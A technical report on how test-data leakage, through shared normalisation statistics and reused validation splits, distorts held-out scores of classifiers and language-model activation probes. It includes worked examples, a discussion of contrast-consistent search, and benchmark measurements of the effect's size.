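# Test-data leakage through shared normalisation and reused validation splits in classifier and probe evaluation

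## What a held-out score is supposed to measure

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, for example marking an email as spam or a request as harmful. Researchers fit it to labelled examples and usually report its score on other examples that they held back from the fitting. This held-out score estimates how well the classifier will perform on future data, which nobody can measure in advance. Leakage occurs when the examples used to compute the score influence how the classifier is fitted or chosen. It often makes the score too high, and readers can't detect this from the score alone.

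This report covers two ways that test data can leak into an evaluation. The first is scaling the inputs with means and standard deviations computed partly from the test examples. The second is choosing a model by its validation score and then reporting that same score as a test score. Both errors occur across machine learning, including in studies of probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on the internal activations of language models.

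### Why untouched rows give an unbiased estimate

Take a classifier f that somebody has already fitted and will not change again. Let P be the probability distribution from which future inputs X and their true labels Y will come. The expected accuracy of f is the probability that it labels a fresh example correctly:

A(f) = Pr[f(X) = Y], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

*Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, describes what a held-out score should measure in general terms as the expected loss on a random future example. The loss can be any measure, not just whether the prediction is right or wrong.

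Nobody can compute A(f) directly, because nobody has P. But an evaluator can count how often f is right on n labelled rows (a row is one example with its label) and divide by n. If each row comes from P and played no part in making f, then f has probability A(f) of being right on it, by the definition above. The expected number of correct answers is therefore n × A(f), and the expected fraction is A(f). This makes the fraction an unbiased estimate, meaning that it can be too high or too low on a given sample but has no systematic error in either direction. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) states this result for any sample size, so an estimate from twenty untouched rows is unbiased, though much noisier than one from twenty thousand.

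The derivation requires that the scored rows played no part in fitting f or in choosing it over other candidates, and that they resemble the data the claim is about.

Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) argue in *Data Leakage in Notebooks* that the whole process of building a model, not just the training set, should be independent of the evaluation data. They count a person who looks at the data and then changes the pipeline as part of that process. Their example program generates 200 rows of 10,000 random features with random labels, so no classifier can do better than 0.5 accuracy on new data. It then selects the 25 features most strongly associated with the labels across all 200 rows, splits the rows, and trains a classifier on one part. The test accuracy is 0.76 because the test labels helped to select the features, even though no test row was in the training set.

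Untouched test rows can still fail the second condition. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a histopathology study that had data from the same patients on both sides of the split, although its claim concerned new patients. The same problem arises with prompts when two versions of one request fall on opposite sides. A group split prevents this by keeping related rows together, but it doesn't address change over time. The University of Edinburgh notes call the assumption that test rows come from the distribution of interest a big one that is usually wrong.

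A(f) describes only one fitted classifier. Many papers are meant to support a broader claim, that a method works, so Eve and colleagues define a second quantity, the expected performance averaged over training sets of a given size and over random seeds. The method being tested can include tuning and early stopping, as long as they use only the training portion of the data.

### The three partitions

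Researchers usually have several candidate classifiers to compare, each a full configuration of layer, token position, penalty strength, seed and stopping point. Comparing them also requires data, so researchers customarily divide the labelled rows into three splits. They fit each candidate's parameters on the training split. They use the validation split to rank the candidates and to make any other choice based on scores, such as the decision threshold. They use the test split only once, at the end, to score the selected candidate.

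Yang and colleagues observe that validation and test scores come from the same function call, so the code alone often does not show which is which. The scores differ in how people use them. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) class any subset used to decide when a network stops training as development data, whatever it is called.

A validation split used to choose between models only has to show their relative performance, whereas a published score is a claim about absolute performance. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, points out that a bias shared by all candidates doesn't change their ranking. Three models with estimated accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65% keep their order if every estimate drops by ten points, but reporting the best model's accuracy as 65% would still be badly wrong.

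When labelled data are scarce, many researchers replace the fixed validation split with cross-validation. They divide the rows into, say, five folds, fit the model five times, each time on four of the folds, score each fit on the fold left out, and average the five scores. Once they have used that average to choose a candidate, it is a selection score, just as a score on a fixed validation split would be.

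### Probes, and an example to carry through

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes these activations as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. This work informed the probes Google has since deployed in its Gemini models. Probes are appealing because the model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe.

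Training one takes few steps. The researcher runs each labelled prompt through the language model and records the activations at a chosen layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. Each prompt is now a vector x with a label. Logistic regression then finds a weight for every feature and a constant b so that the score

s = σ(w·x + b)

is close to 1 for positive prompts and close to 0 for negative ones. Here σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a penalty on large weights restrains the fit. For a new prompt, the researcher records the activations at the same layer and computes s. If s exceeds a threshold, the probe counts the prompt as positive.

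Kramár and colleagues use each prompt in only one of their training, validation and test splits. They set the threshold on validation data and deliberately give the test data a different distribution, including long-context attacks and existing jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) that appear in neither of the other splits. Their claim is about production traffic, so they try to meet the second condition as well as the first.

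In the running example, a researcher splits 1,000 labelled prompts into 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing, with equal numbers of positives and negatives in each split. The language model has 32 layers with 4,096 features per layer, the dimensions of Meta's Llama-3-8B. The researcher fits one probe per layer, which makes 32 candidates.

Published studies work at about this scale. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) describes probes on Llama-3-8B with 1,500 training and 500 test instances for each of 16 benchmark subsets. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) fits one logistic-regression probe per layer to datasets of 400 and 600 posts.

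Held-out data are essential when a probe has 4,096 features and only 600 training rows. Except in degenerate cases, a flat boundary can perfectly separate 600 points in 4,096 dimensions however they are labelled, even at random. A lightly penalised probe can therefore reach 100% accuracy on its training rows even if the activations contain no information about the property.

### Accuracy, AUROC and the standard error

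Accuracy is the fraction of rows that the classifier labels correctly, and it depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a probe that ranks prompts almost perfectly but scores all of them above 0.5 will have an accuracy of 50% on balanced data.

Probe studies often prefer AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it avoids this dependence. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The test split of the running example has 100 positives and 100 negatives, which make 10,000 pairs, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the positive has the higher score (a tie counts as half). An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance level.

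Either number comes from a finite sample and would differ on another. For accuracy the size of this wobble has a simple formula, which Raschka derives by treating each row as an independent trial that the classifier gets right or wrong. If the accuracy is p on n rows, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and an approximate 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side. A probe that labels 160 of the 200 test prompts correctly has p = 0.80 and a standard error of 0.028, so the interval stretches from about 0.74 to 0.86. Halving its width would take 800 test prompts. The formula does not carry over to AUROC, because the 10,000 pairs share only 200 rows and are far from independent.

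*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) reports probe accuracies of 0.72 to 0.77 for five language models on an evaluation split of 152 samples. At that size the standard error is about 0.035, so the whole spread is less than one and a half standard errors, and the ranking of the five models means little. The same models scored 0.49 to 0.52 when asked outright for a yes or no, and that gap of more than 20 points is well beyond sampling noise.

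The standard error also assumes that the rows are independent, which unbiasedness does not require. For related rows, Baygin and colleagues approximate the effective sample size by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of rows per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the 200 test prompts were 100 requests in two versions each, with a correlation of 0.6, they would carry about as much information as 125 independent prompts.

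### The two errors

The first error is in scaling. Before fitting, many researchers scale each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. These means and standard deviations are the normalisation statistics, 4,096 of each per layer in the running example, and they should come from the 600 training rows. The error is to compute them from the training and test rows together. The test inputs then affect the scale on which the researcher fits and scores the probe. These are called pooled statistics, and they can result from calling the scaler one line too early in the code, before the split. A variant of the error scales the test rows by their own means and standard deviations, called test-own statistics.

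The second error is reporting a probe's score on the same data used to select it. Suppose a researcher scores all 32 probes on the 200 validation prompts, finds that the layer 17 probe did best, and publishes its validation score as its performance on held-out data. The researcher didn't fit the probe on those prompts but did use them to choose it, so its score on them will on average exceed its score on new data. The expected excess is the selection bias. Scoring all 32 probes on the test split and reporting the highest result is the same error.

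### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers checked machine-learning papers in their own field for mistakes. In 2023 they had 22 such reviews from 17 fields, which together identified 294 papers affected by leakage. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields when they last updated its table in May 2024. They present the 2023 count as a lower bound because fields use different words for the same mistake and most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The count can't be converted into a rate because the reviews were not sampled from a defined population.

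The list also covers much more than the two errors at issue. In ten of the 41 reviews, the faults include preprocessing training and test data together, a category that covers filling in missing values and duplicating rare cases as well as scaling. Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types, but reporting a winning validation score is not a separate type.

The scan by Yang and colleagues is the better source for leakage rates. They wrote a program that traces how data flow through Jupyter notebooks and ran it on 107,603 notebooks from GitHub repositories created in September 2021. The program flagged preprocessing leakage when statistics from the evaluation rows reached the training data, and repeated test use when a notebook scored its evaluation data more than once and kept no independent test data.

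| Notebooks | Number | Preprocessing leakage | Repeated test use | Any leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from GitHub | 107,603 | 12.3% | 18.5% | 29.6% |
| Popular (10 or more stars) | 920 | 4.9% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| Tutorials | 1,157 | 3.9% | 11.3% | 16.2% |
| Course assignments | 7,576 | 13.9% | 22.0% | 33.0% |

The last column also counts notebooks whose training and test rows overlap. Among the notebooks that scale their data, the program flagged 32.9% for preprocessing leakage. This figure corresponds most closely to the first error.

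These percentages are probably too low. When the team labelled 100 notebooks by hand, they found preprocessing leakage in 20 and repeated test use in 32. On that sample, one of the program's 41 flags was a false alarm, and it missed 19 of 59 real cases. The figure for repeated test use could still overstate the problem, because a notebook's author may have kept a proper test set in another file, and a flag does not establish that anyone published the best score. Many public notebooks are coursework or hobby projects, so the rates may not hold for research code. Yang and colleagues counted cases of leakage but did not measure how much it changed the scores.

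## How normalisation statistics carry test information into the score

The features in a layer's activations can differ widely in size. One may vary by hundredths from prompt to prompt and another by tens. The small one then needs a far larger weight to have the same influence on a probe's score, and a penalty on large weights will hold it back for no good reason. Researchers commonly remove the difference with the z-score. For feature j of a row x,

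z_j = (x_j − μ_j) / τ_j,

where μ_j is the feature's mean and τ_j its standard deviation over some set of rows. On those rows the scaled feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The formula leaves open which rows they are, and that choice decides whether the test score describes what will happen to new inputs.

### Four choices of rows

The standard practice is to compute the means and standard deviations from the training rows alone and apply them to all other data. Test prompts and prompts that arrive after deployment are then normalised in the same way, using statistics computed without them, so the test score reflects deployment conditions. Course solutions from the University of Washington state that normalisation values should come only from the training set and be reused on validation and test data. They add that under min-max scaling, which maps the training rows onto the range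 from 0 to 1, some new rows will fall outside that range. This is harmless because new data do contain values that the training data lacked.

With pooled statistics, the researcher would still normalise a new prompt in deployment using the same stored numbers as for the test prompts. Unlike the new prompt, however, the test prompts helped to set those numbers. The test score therefore only approximates performance in deployment, and how closely it does so depends on the number of rows, the model and the data.

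Normalising test data with its own mean and standard deviation requires a batch. For a new prompt that arrives alone, the mean is the prompt's own value and the standard deviation is zero, so the z-score is zero divided by zero. A deployed probe therefore can't apply the normalisation used for the reported score unless its inputs arrive in groups.

Scaling each class separately is impossible in deployment, because choosing the mean and standard deviation requires the label, which is unknown for a new input. Doing it on test rows can lower or raise the score. Subtracting each class's own mean gives both classes a mean of 0, which removes the difference that a linear probe relies on. But a classifier that responds to exact values can score higher. For example, a feature that equals 1 for half of the positives and a fifth of the negatives, and 0 for the rest, allows an accuracy of 65% on balanced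 data. After separate scaling, the positives have the values −1 and 1 and the negatives −0.5 and 2, so a decision tree can identify the class of every row. This mistake can go unnoticed if positives and negatives are stored in separate files and a script scales each file as it loads.

### One feature, worked through

Suppose that one feature has mean 0 and variance 1 on the 800 training and validation rows, and mean 1 and variance 1 on the 200 test rows, perhaps because the test prompts are longer. The pooled mean is

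(800 × 0 + 200 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.2.

The pooled variance is the variance within the two groups plus the spread between their means:

1 + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² = 1.16,

which makes the pooled standard deviation about 1.08. A test row with the value 1 becomes (1 − 0.2)/1.08, or 0.74, where clean statistics would have left it at 1.

| Rows that supply the statistics for the test split | Training row at 0 becomes | Test row at 1 becomes | Gap |
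|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All rows, pooled | −0.19 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Test rows alone (training rows keep their own) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drop from 1 to 0.74 overstates how much of the shift between training and test data pooling removes, because pooling also moves the training rows, and the researcher fits the probe to the moved rows. The gap between a typical training row and a typical test row shrinks only from 1 to 0.93, entirely because of the larger standard deviation. Normalising the test data with its own statistics removes the gap completely, so a probe that would have failed on the longer prompts because of this shift may appear to work on them.

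The full drop to 0.74 matters if fitting and testing use different normalisation statistics. This happens when a researcher fits the probe on rows scaled by the training statistics, then recomputes the scaler on the training and test rows together and applies it only to the test rows.

The 800 rows in this example include the validation split. Normalisation statistics computed from the training and validation rows together do not contaminate the test score, because they use no test rows, but they do contaminate the validation scores that the researcher uses to compare candidates.

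### Why a row that helped set the scale differs from a new row

Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, give the leak a precise definition. They take n training rows and m held-out rows. A procedure looks at the inputs of all n + m rows, without their labels, and returns a transformation T, such as a z-score with particular means and standard deviations. A learning algorithm then fits a predictor f to the transformed training rows. The bias is

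bias = E[e_val − e_gen],

where e_val is the average loss on the held-out rows, e_gen is the expected loss on a fresh row that goes through the same T and the same f, and E averages over random datasets. Because both errors belong to the same fitted model, their difference isolates the effect of the held-out rows' part in setting T. A positive bias means that the measured error is too high and the model looks worse than it is. The same definition covers cross-validation, with each fold in turn as the held-out rows.

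If T were fixed in advance, transformed held-out rows and fresh rows would have the same distribution, and the bias would be zero. This equality fails when the held-out rows help to determine T. In the simplest case, centring, the mean comes from N independent rows whose feature has variance V. Each row contributes 1/N of the mean, so the mean is on average slightly closer to it than to a fresh row. The difference between a row and the mean has variance V(1 − 1/N) if the mean includes that row and V(1 + 1/N) if the row is fresh. The first variance is 0.2% below the second with 1,000 rows and about 10% below it with 20.

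Standard deviations have a similar effect, because an extreme row inflates the standard deviation used to scale it. If a row is one of the N rows used to compute the mean and standard deviation, it can lie at most √(N − 1) standard deviations from the mean, which is about 4.4 for 20 rows. This limit doesn't apply to a row that was not used to compute them.

What this does to a score depends on the model. Moscovich and Rosset work out the case of rescaling before the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights and so shrinks them towards zero. They draw p independent, normally distributed features and random true weights, and divide each feature by its standard deviation over all n + m rows. The full lasso has no closed formula in general, so they analyse a simplified version that fits each feature separately, on outcomes without noise. With a penalty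 of strength λ, the bias is

bias = p × E[Cov(c², x²)],

where x is a held-out row's value on one feature and c is the part of that feature's true weight that the penalty removes, which can't exceed λτ/n. Suppose that x happens to be very large. It raises the feature's standard deviation τ, which raises the limit λτ/n, so the lasso removes more of the weight. The prediction error from this feature is the removed part times x, and x is large. Heavy shrinkage and large values therefore tend to coincide on held-out rows, while a fresh row's value has no connection with τ. Moscovich and Rosset prove that the bias is always above zero in this setting. The leak raises the measured error, which is the opposite of what most people expect from leakage.

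Their simulations of the ordinary lasso agree with the theorem when there are five features but not when there are 10,000. The simplified model approximates the ordinary lasso well only while the features are nearly uncorrelated in the training sample, which they aren't when features far outnumber rows. A probe with 4,096 features and 600 training rows also has too many features for the approximation to hold, so the theorem doesn't predict the direction of its bias.

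In another of the paper's examples, the bias has the opposite sign. The only input is a category, and the preprocessing puts every category that occurs fewer than twice in the whole dataset into a "rare" group, for which the model predicts 0. Suppose there are 20 equally likely categories, 20 training rows and one held-out row. The held-out row counts towards its own category, so its category needs only one training row to stay out of the rare group, whereas a fresh row's category must occur at least twice among the 21 rows. If the outcomes have no noise, the paper's formulas give an expected squared error of 0.36 on the held-out row and 0.72 on a fresh one, so the measured error is half the true error even though the preprocessing uses no labels.

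### When the bias vanishes, and why no general bound exists

In all three of Moscovich and Rosset's examples, the bias goes to zero as the data grow and the number of features stays fixed. For rescaling, this happens because with enough rows every estimated standard deviation converges to its true value, and no single row can change it much.

Their third example is a filter that keeps the features with the highest variance over all rows. In a simplified version that keeps one feature, the bias grows without limit, in proportion to p/n, as the number of features p increases and the number of rows n stays fixed. This result concerns selecting features, not scaling them, so it doesn't show that pooled scaling can bias a probe's score without limit. It does show that whether the bias vanishes with more data depends on the number of rows relative to the number of features.

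They also show that no guarantee can cover every label-free step, using a deliberately absurd transformation that leaves the n + m inputs in the dataset unchanged and replaces any other input with a constant. Suppose the outcome equals the input, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Linear regression then learns the relation perfectly and has a held-out error of 0. But every new input becomes the constant, so the expected squared error on new data is at least 1, however large the dataset.

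Nobody would use that transformation, and the z-score is much better behaved. Moscovich and Rosset sketch two ways to get a guarantee for reasonable procedures. First, the bias goes to zero if the estimated transformation converges to a fixed one across the whole range of inputs and small changes to the training rows barely affect the learning algorithm's output. The z-score meets the first of these conditions on a bounded range of inputs. Second, if replacing any one row can change the loss on any input by at most γ, then with high probability the gap between held-out and true error is at most of the order of γ log(n + m) plus a term that shrinks like 1/√m. Pooled scaling is therefore safest with many rows and a strongly regularised model.

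### The dispute with the textbook

The paper is partly a reply to *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a widely used textbook by Hastie and colleagues (2009). The textbook says that cross-validation must cover every modelling step that uses labels, but it exempts unsupervised screening. For example, a researcher with 50 samples may keep the 1,000 features with the highest variance across all 50 before holding any out. The textbook's reason is that this filter ignores the class labels, so it "does not give the predictors an unfair advantage".

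Moscovich and Rosset tested a similar example. They generated data in which a few features had high variance, kept the features with the highest variance over all rows, fitted a linear regression to the training rows, and averaged the results over 100,000 runs. In small samples, the held-out error was clearly higher than the error on fresh rows. The filter tends to keep features that happen to take extreme values on the held-out rows, and those values produce large errors.

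People use a held-out score because it is unbiased, and the filter biases it, whatever the direction. Read narrowly, the textbook's claim still holds in this test, since a leak that makes the model look worse is hardly an unfair advantage. But the rare-category example refutes the general claim, because there a label-free step does give an advantage. In a further experiment, Moscovich and Rosset chose the lasso's penalty by cross-validation on data that they had rescaled beforehand, and the chosen models did slightly worse on new data than models chosen with clean scaling.

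The textbook's advice does little harm when the step is stable, meaning that it gives nearly the same result on different samples. One real dataset in the paper records chemical properties of superconductors on very different scales. In 995 of 1,000 random samples of 20 chemicals, the variance filter kept the same ten features, so the held-out rows had almost no influence on the result. Means and standard deviations are also stable when the samples are large and the training and test rows come from the same distribution. They are least stable in small studies and under distribution shift.

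Many researchers have followed the advice. Moscovich and Rosset read the 20 papers in *Science* from January 2017 to July 2018 that used cross-validated prediction, and judged that seven had preprocessed the whole dataset before cross-validation, including two that had standardised their features. They also note that the user guide for LIBSVM, a popular package for training classifiers, recommends scaling the entire dataset before splitting it.

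### What pooled scaling can change in a linear probe

For some linear probes, pooled statistics change nothing at all. Before the squeezing function, the probe computes w·z + b. Substituting the z-score gives

w·z + b = Σ v_j x_j + c, with v_j = w_j/τ_j and c = b − Σ w_j μ_j/τ_j.

Any linear function of the scaled features is also a linear function of the raw features, and vice versa. Scaling with different means and standard deviations gives the same set of functions, but with different weights.

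Unpenalised logistic regression finds the function that makes the training labels most probable, and this probability depends only on the function's scores. Exactly one function is best if the data are non-separable, meaning that no flat boundary classifies every training row correctly, and no feature is a combination of the others. Under these conditions, and if training and test rows are normalised with the same statistics, switching from training statistics to pooled statistics changes w and b in a way that exactly cancels the new scaling. Every prediction, and therefore the test score, stays the same.

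Penalties break the invariance. A common penalty is λ Σ w_j², which in raw units equals λ Σ τ_j² v_j², so each squared raw weight is multiplied by its feature's variance. In the worked example, pooling raises that variance from 1 to 1.16, which increases the penalty on a given raw weight by 16%. The increase is largest for the features whose means differ most between training and test data. Pooled scaling therefore makes the probe rely less on features that shift, using information about the test distribution that wouldn't be available if training used no test data. This will often improve the score on that test set. The pooled means have no such effect unless the software also penalises b, because an unpenalised b can adjust to offset them.

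Early stopping has a similar effect. Gradient descent run to convergence on an unpenalised, non-separable problem reaches the same function regardless of scaling. Before then, each raw weight changes at a rate proportional to 1/τ_j². The weight of the feature in the example would change about 14% more slowly under pooled scaling, so its value would still depend on the scaling if training stopped early.

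A difference-of-means probe skips the optimisation altogether. It uses the mean of the positive training rows minus the mean of the negative ones as its weights. If D_j is that difference in raw units, the score on scaled features is

Σ D_j (x_j − μ_j) / τ_j².

The means only add the same constant to every score. The standard deviations change how much each feature counts, so they can change the ranking of the prompts and therefore the AUROC.

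With separable data, unpenalised logistic regression has no best solution, because making all the weights larger always improves the fit. The result then depends on when the optimiser stops or on any small penalty the software applies, and the effect of either depends on how the features are scaled. The running example, with 600 training rows and 4,096 features, is separable. A typical probe on a language model therefore falls outside the invariant case, and the size of the change has to be measured, as the next section discusses.

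If the test rows are normalised with a different mean from the training rows, while the probe and the standard deviations stay the same, every raw test score shifts by the same constant. The order of the prompts doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same, but prompts near the threshold can cross it, which can change the accuracy. This fault therefore can't be detected in a study that reports only AUROC.

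### Scaling a test batch by its own statistics

Normalising test data with its own statistics produces this kind of shift, and the size of the shift depends on which prompts are in the batch. For example, a probe might use a single feature that is normally distributed within each class, with mean −2 for negative prompts, mean +2 for positive prompts, and standard deviation 1 for both. The training set is balanced, so its mean is 0, and the probe flags any prompt above 0. Dividing by a standard deviation can't change which side of 0 a prompt falls on, so only the centring can change the probe's predictions.

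| Positives in the batch | Batch mean | Negatives wrongly flagged, training mean | Negatives wrongly flagged, batch's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | −1.6 | 2% | 34% |
| 0% | −2 | 2% | 50% |

In the last row, every prompt is negative. Centring on the batch mean moves the middle of the batch onto the threshold, so about half of the prompts score above it. A batch of 200 harmless requests then produces about 100 false positives instead of about five. The AUROC is 0.998 in both mixed batches, with either mean.

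A prompt's score now depends on the other prompts in its batch. A prompt with the value −1 stays below the threshold in a balanced batch, but in the batch with 10% positives, the same prompt's value becomes +0.6 and the probe flags it.

Probe studies usually test on balanced data, which hides this failure because the batch mean falls midway between the classes, as it did in training. Centring a balanced batch also leaks the fact that half of the test labels are positive. Traffic to a deployed detector is rarely balanced. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a probe whose inputs are centred on their own mean would flag almost half of all requests.

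### The case of contrast-consistent search

One well-known probe method has normalisation at its centre. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones without using any labels. They append "Yes" to each question to make one statement and "No" to make another, and record the activations for both. A linear probe turns these into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" statement and the "No" statement are true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

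[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term rules out the trivial solution in which both probabilities are always 0.5. The probe answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and comparing the result with 0.5.

The two statements in a pair differ in their truth and in their final word, so a probe could satisfy the loss by detecting that word. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of all "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements using their own mean. They also divide each half by a measure of its overall size, which they describe as less essential. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the step as a full z-score for each half, and adds a clustering step to remove other prominent features unrelated to knowledge.

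Each half contains both true and false statements, so centring the halves separately is not the same as scaling each class separately. The researcher wrote the "Yes" or "No" and can do the same for any new question, so choosing the right mean does not require knowing the correct answer. Centring true and false statements separately would require the labels that the method is meant to do without.

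The centred values in each half still depend on the mix of answers. Suppose that truth adds t to an activation along some direction and falsehood subtracts t, and that "Yes" is correct for a share q of the questions. The mean of the "Yes" half along this direction is then (2q − 1)t. After centring, the "Yes" statement is at 2(1 − q)t when "Yes" is correct and −2qt when "No" is. With q = 0.5 these values are t and −t. With q = 0.9 they are 0.2t and −1.8t, so nine questions in ten end up close to the boundary. If "Yes" is correct every time, the truth signal disappears. The "No" half has the same values with opposite signs. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets, which kept q at the favourable value of 0.5.

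The zero-shot baseline in the CCS paper, which reads the answer from the model's output, suggests how much knowing the class balance can help. Setting its threshold so that half of the answers went each way raised its accuracy, averaged over five models, from 62.8% to 67.2%. CCS reached 71.2%, and the paper compares this with the calibrated 67.2%, which is the fairer comparison.

It is harder to establish which rows supply the means at test time. The experiments used up to 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets, with 60% for training and 40% for testing. The paper defines the two means over a set of n pairs without separating training pairs from test pairs. It is clearer about the transfer experiments, which train the probe on one dataset and test it on another. Burns and colleagues normalised each dataset separately, so the target dataset supplied its own means. A probe trained on Amazon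 product reviews had an average transfer accuracy of 71.8%, slightly above the 71.2% for training and testing on the same dataset. This is good evidence that the direction transfers to a new task when unlabelled questions from that task are available for centring, but it doesn't show that the probe would work on a single question from an unfamiliar task.

Two second-hand accounts describe the code, and neither reports means taken from the training rows alone. *Discovering latent knowledge without supervision*, a blog post explaining the method, takes much of its code from the CCS authors' repository. Its accuracy function subtracts the test rows' own mean from each half, so the statistics are test-own. The demonstration uses 100 reviews and tests on 25 pairs, so each test row contributes 4% of the mean subtracted from it. The post reports an accuracy of 0.84 (21 of 25 correct). *Bugs of the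 Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list of faults, reports that normalisation took place before the split, which would make the statistics pooled, and calls this bad practice that could cause overfitting. The release included both a repository and a zip file, and the list doesn't attribute this fault to either, so the two accounts may describe different code.

According to the same list, the repository left out variance scaling by default, although it "matters a lot when you have the slightest amount of regularization". The penalty argument for linear probes also implies that scaling matters under regularization.

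A method that never uses labels still needs separate training and test rows if the claim is about questions that nobody has collected yet, as the examples in Moscovich and Rosset show. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, a commenter who refers to CCS as "our method" doubts that the distinction is essential. That doubt is reasonable if the aim is to label a fixed collection of questions, all available from the start. The counter-argument in the discussion is that most papers on unsupervised learning do have a test set, and that a difference between training and test results shows why one is needed.

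The evaluation also used test labels to decide which side of the boundary means "true". The CCS loss doesn't determine this, so Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways on each test set and kept the higher figure. Under this rule, a useless probe would average about 52% on 400 test questions and about 58% on 25. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for such probes, adds trainable parameters to avoid the ambiguity. Other work, including *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), has questioned whether the direction CCS finds represents knowledge at all.

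### When a batch's own statistics are legitimate

*Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) argues that what counts as leakage depends on the task. In inductive learning, the usual setting, a model has to work on unseen inputs. In transductive learning, it only has to make predictions for a fixed, known set of inputs, so using those inputs without their labels can be valid because the claim covers only them. Apicella and colleagues apply the same argument to automated scans of public code, such as the one by Yang and colleagues, because a scan that looks only at the code can flag a pattern that is legitimate for the task.

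Suppose a company wants to use a probe to sort an archive of 50,000 old conversations into harmful and harmless. All the conversations are available before the probe scores any of them, so centring them on their own mean is part of the method, and a test that centres its data the same way matches how the probe will be used. A probe that must decide within a fraction of a second whether to block a request has no such batch from which to compute a mean.

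Normalising test data with its own statistics is therefore legitimate when the claim is about batches and the method will receive batches in deployment. The test batches must then resemble the real ones in size and share of positives. If only 1% of the archive is harmful, accuracy on a balanced test batch of 200 is not a useful estimate of accuracy on the archive, for the reason in the table above. All the scores in a batch also share one mean and one standard deviation, so each batch is a single observation of how the method behaves, however many rows it contains. The researcher needs to score several batches and report how much the results vary.

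A deployment that handles inputs one at a time can still adapt to new conditions if the researcher computes normalisation statistics in advance from a sample of unlabelled traffic and stores them. The test rows must then come from outside that sample.

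## How much shared normalisation changes reported scores

Theory doesn't determine the size or even the direction of the effect, so researchers have to measure it. They usually run a paired comparison, evaluating a model twice on the same data and splits, once with normalisation statistics from the training rows alone and once with statistics from the training and test rows together. They then subtract the first score from the second. Everything else stays fixed, so the difference comes from the scaling.

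This paired difference shows how much a published number would have changed if the researcher had scaled correctly. It is not quite the bias that Moscovich and Rosset define, because it compares two fitted models instead of scoring one model on held-out and fresh rows. Pooled statistics also come from more rows, which makes them slightly better estimates.

### Tabular benchmarks

The largest comparison, Roth's *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), used 2,047 tabular datasets with two classes, most of them from the public repository OpenML. The median dataset has 1,901 rows and 18 features. Runs with and without pooled scaling used the same five cross-validation folds and the same random seed. Pooled scaling changed the AUROC by an average of 0.000 for both logistic regression and random forests.

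The random forest result was predictable because trees split on thresholds, such as whether a feature exceeds 3, and scaling preserves the order of the values, so the same splits remain available. Logistic regression is the more informative case, but a small effect is expected in theory there too. With a hundred times as many rows as features, the classes usually overlap and an ordinary penalty has little influence, so the fit is close to the unpenalised, non-separable case, in which pooling changes nothing.

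Roth cut down 239 of the larger datasets to see whether small samples behave differently. Pooled scaling raised the AUROC on average by 0.005 with 50 rows, 0.003 with 100, 0.002 with 200, and no more than 0.001 with 500 or more. For comparison, changing only the random seed of a forest typically moved its AUROC by about 0.003 on the full datasets.

The same paper reports a slightly larger change in the opposite direction. AUROC fell by 0.007 when Roth computed scaling, category encoding and principal component analysis in sequence on all rows. This drop exceeds the 0.005 limit the abstract gives for all nine conditions of this type. Roth attributes it to the fact that preprocessing each fold separately adapts to that fold's data. The drop is also consistent with Moscovich and Rosset's finding that a leak can make a model look worse.

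*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) reached the same conclusion about scaling in a smaller benchmark of six public and two synthetic datasets, with 150 to 6,366 rows and 4 to 150 features. It tested penalised logistic regression, random forests, and a nearest-neighbour classifier that assigns each row the majority label of the five closest training rows. Each model was run on five random splits of each dataset, which gives 120 pairs of runs for scaling. Pooled scaling changed the AUROC by −0.008 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.059 to 0.029. The AUROC rose on four of the eight datasets.

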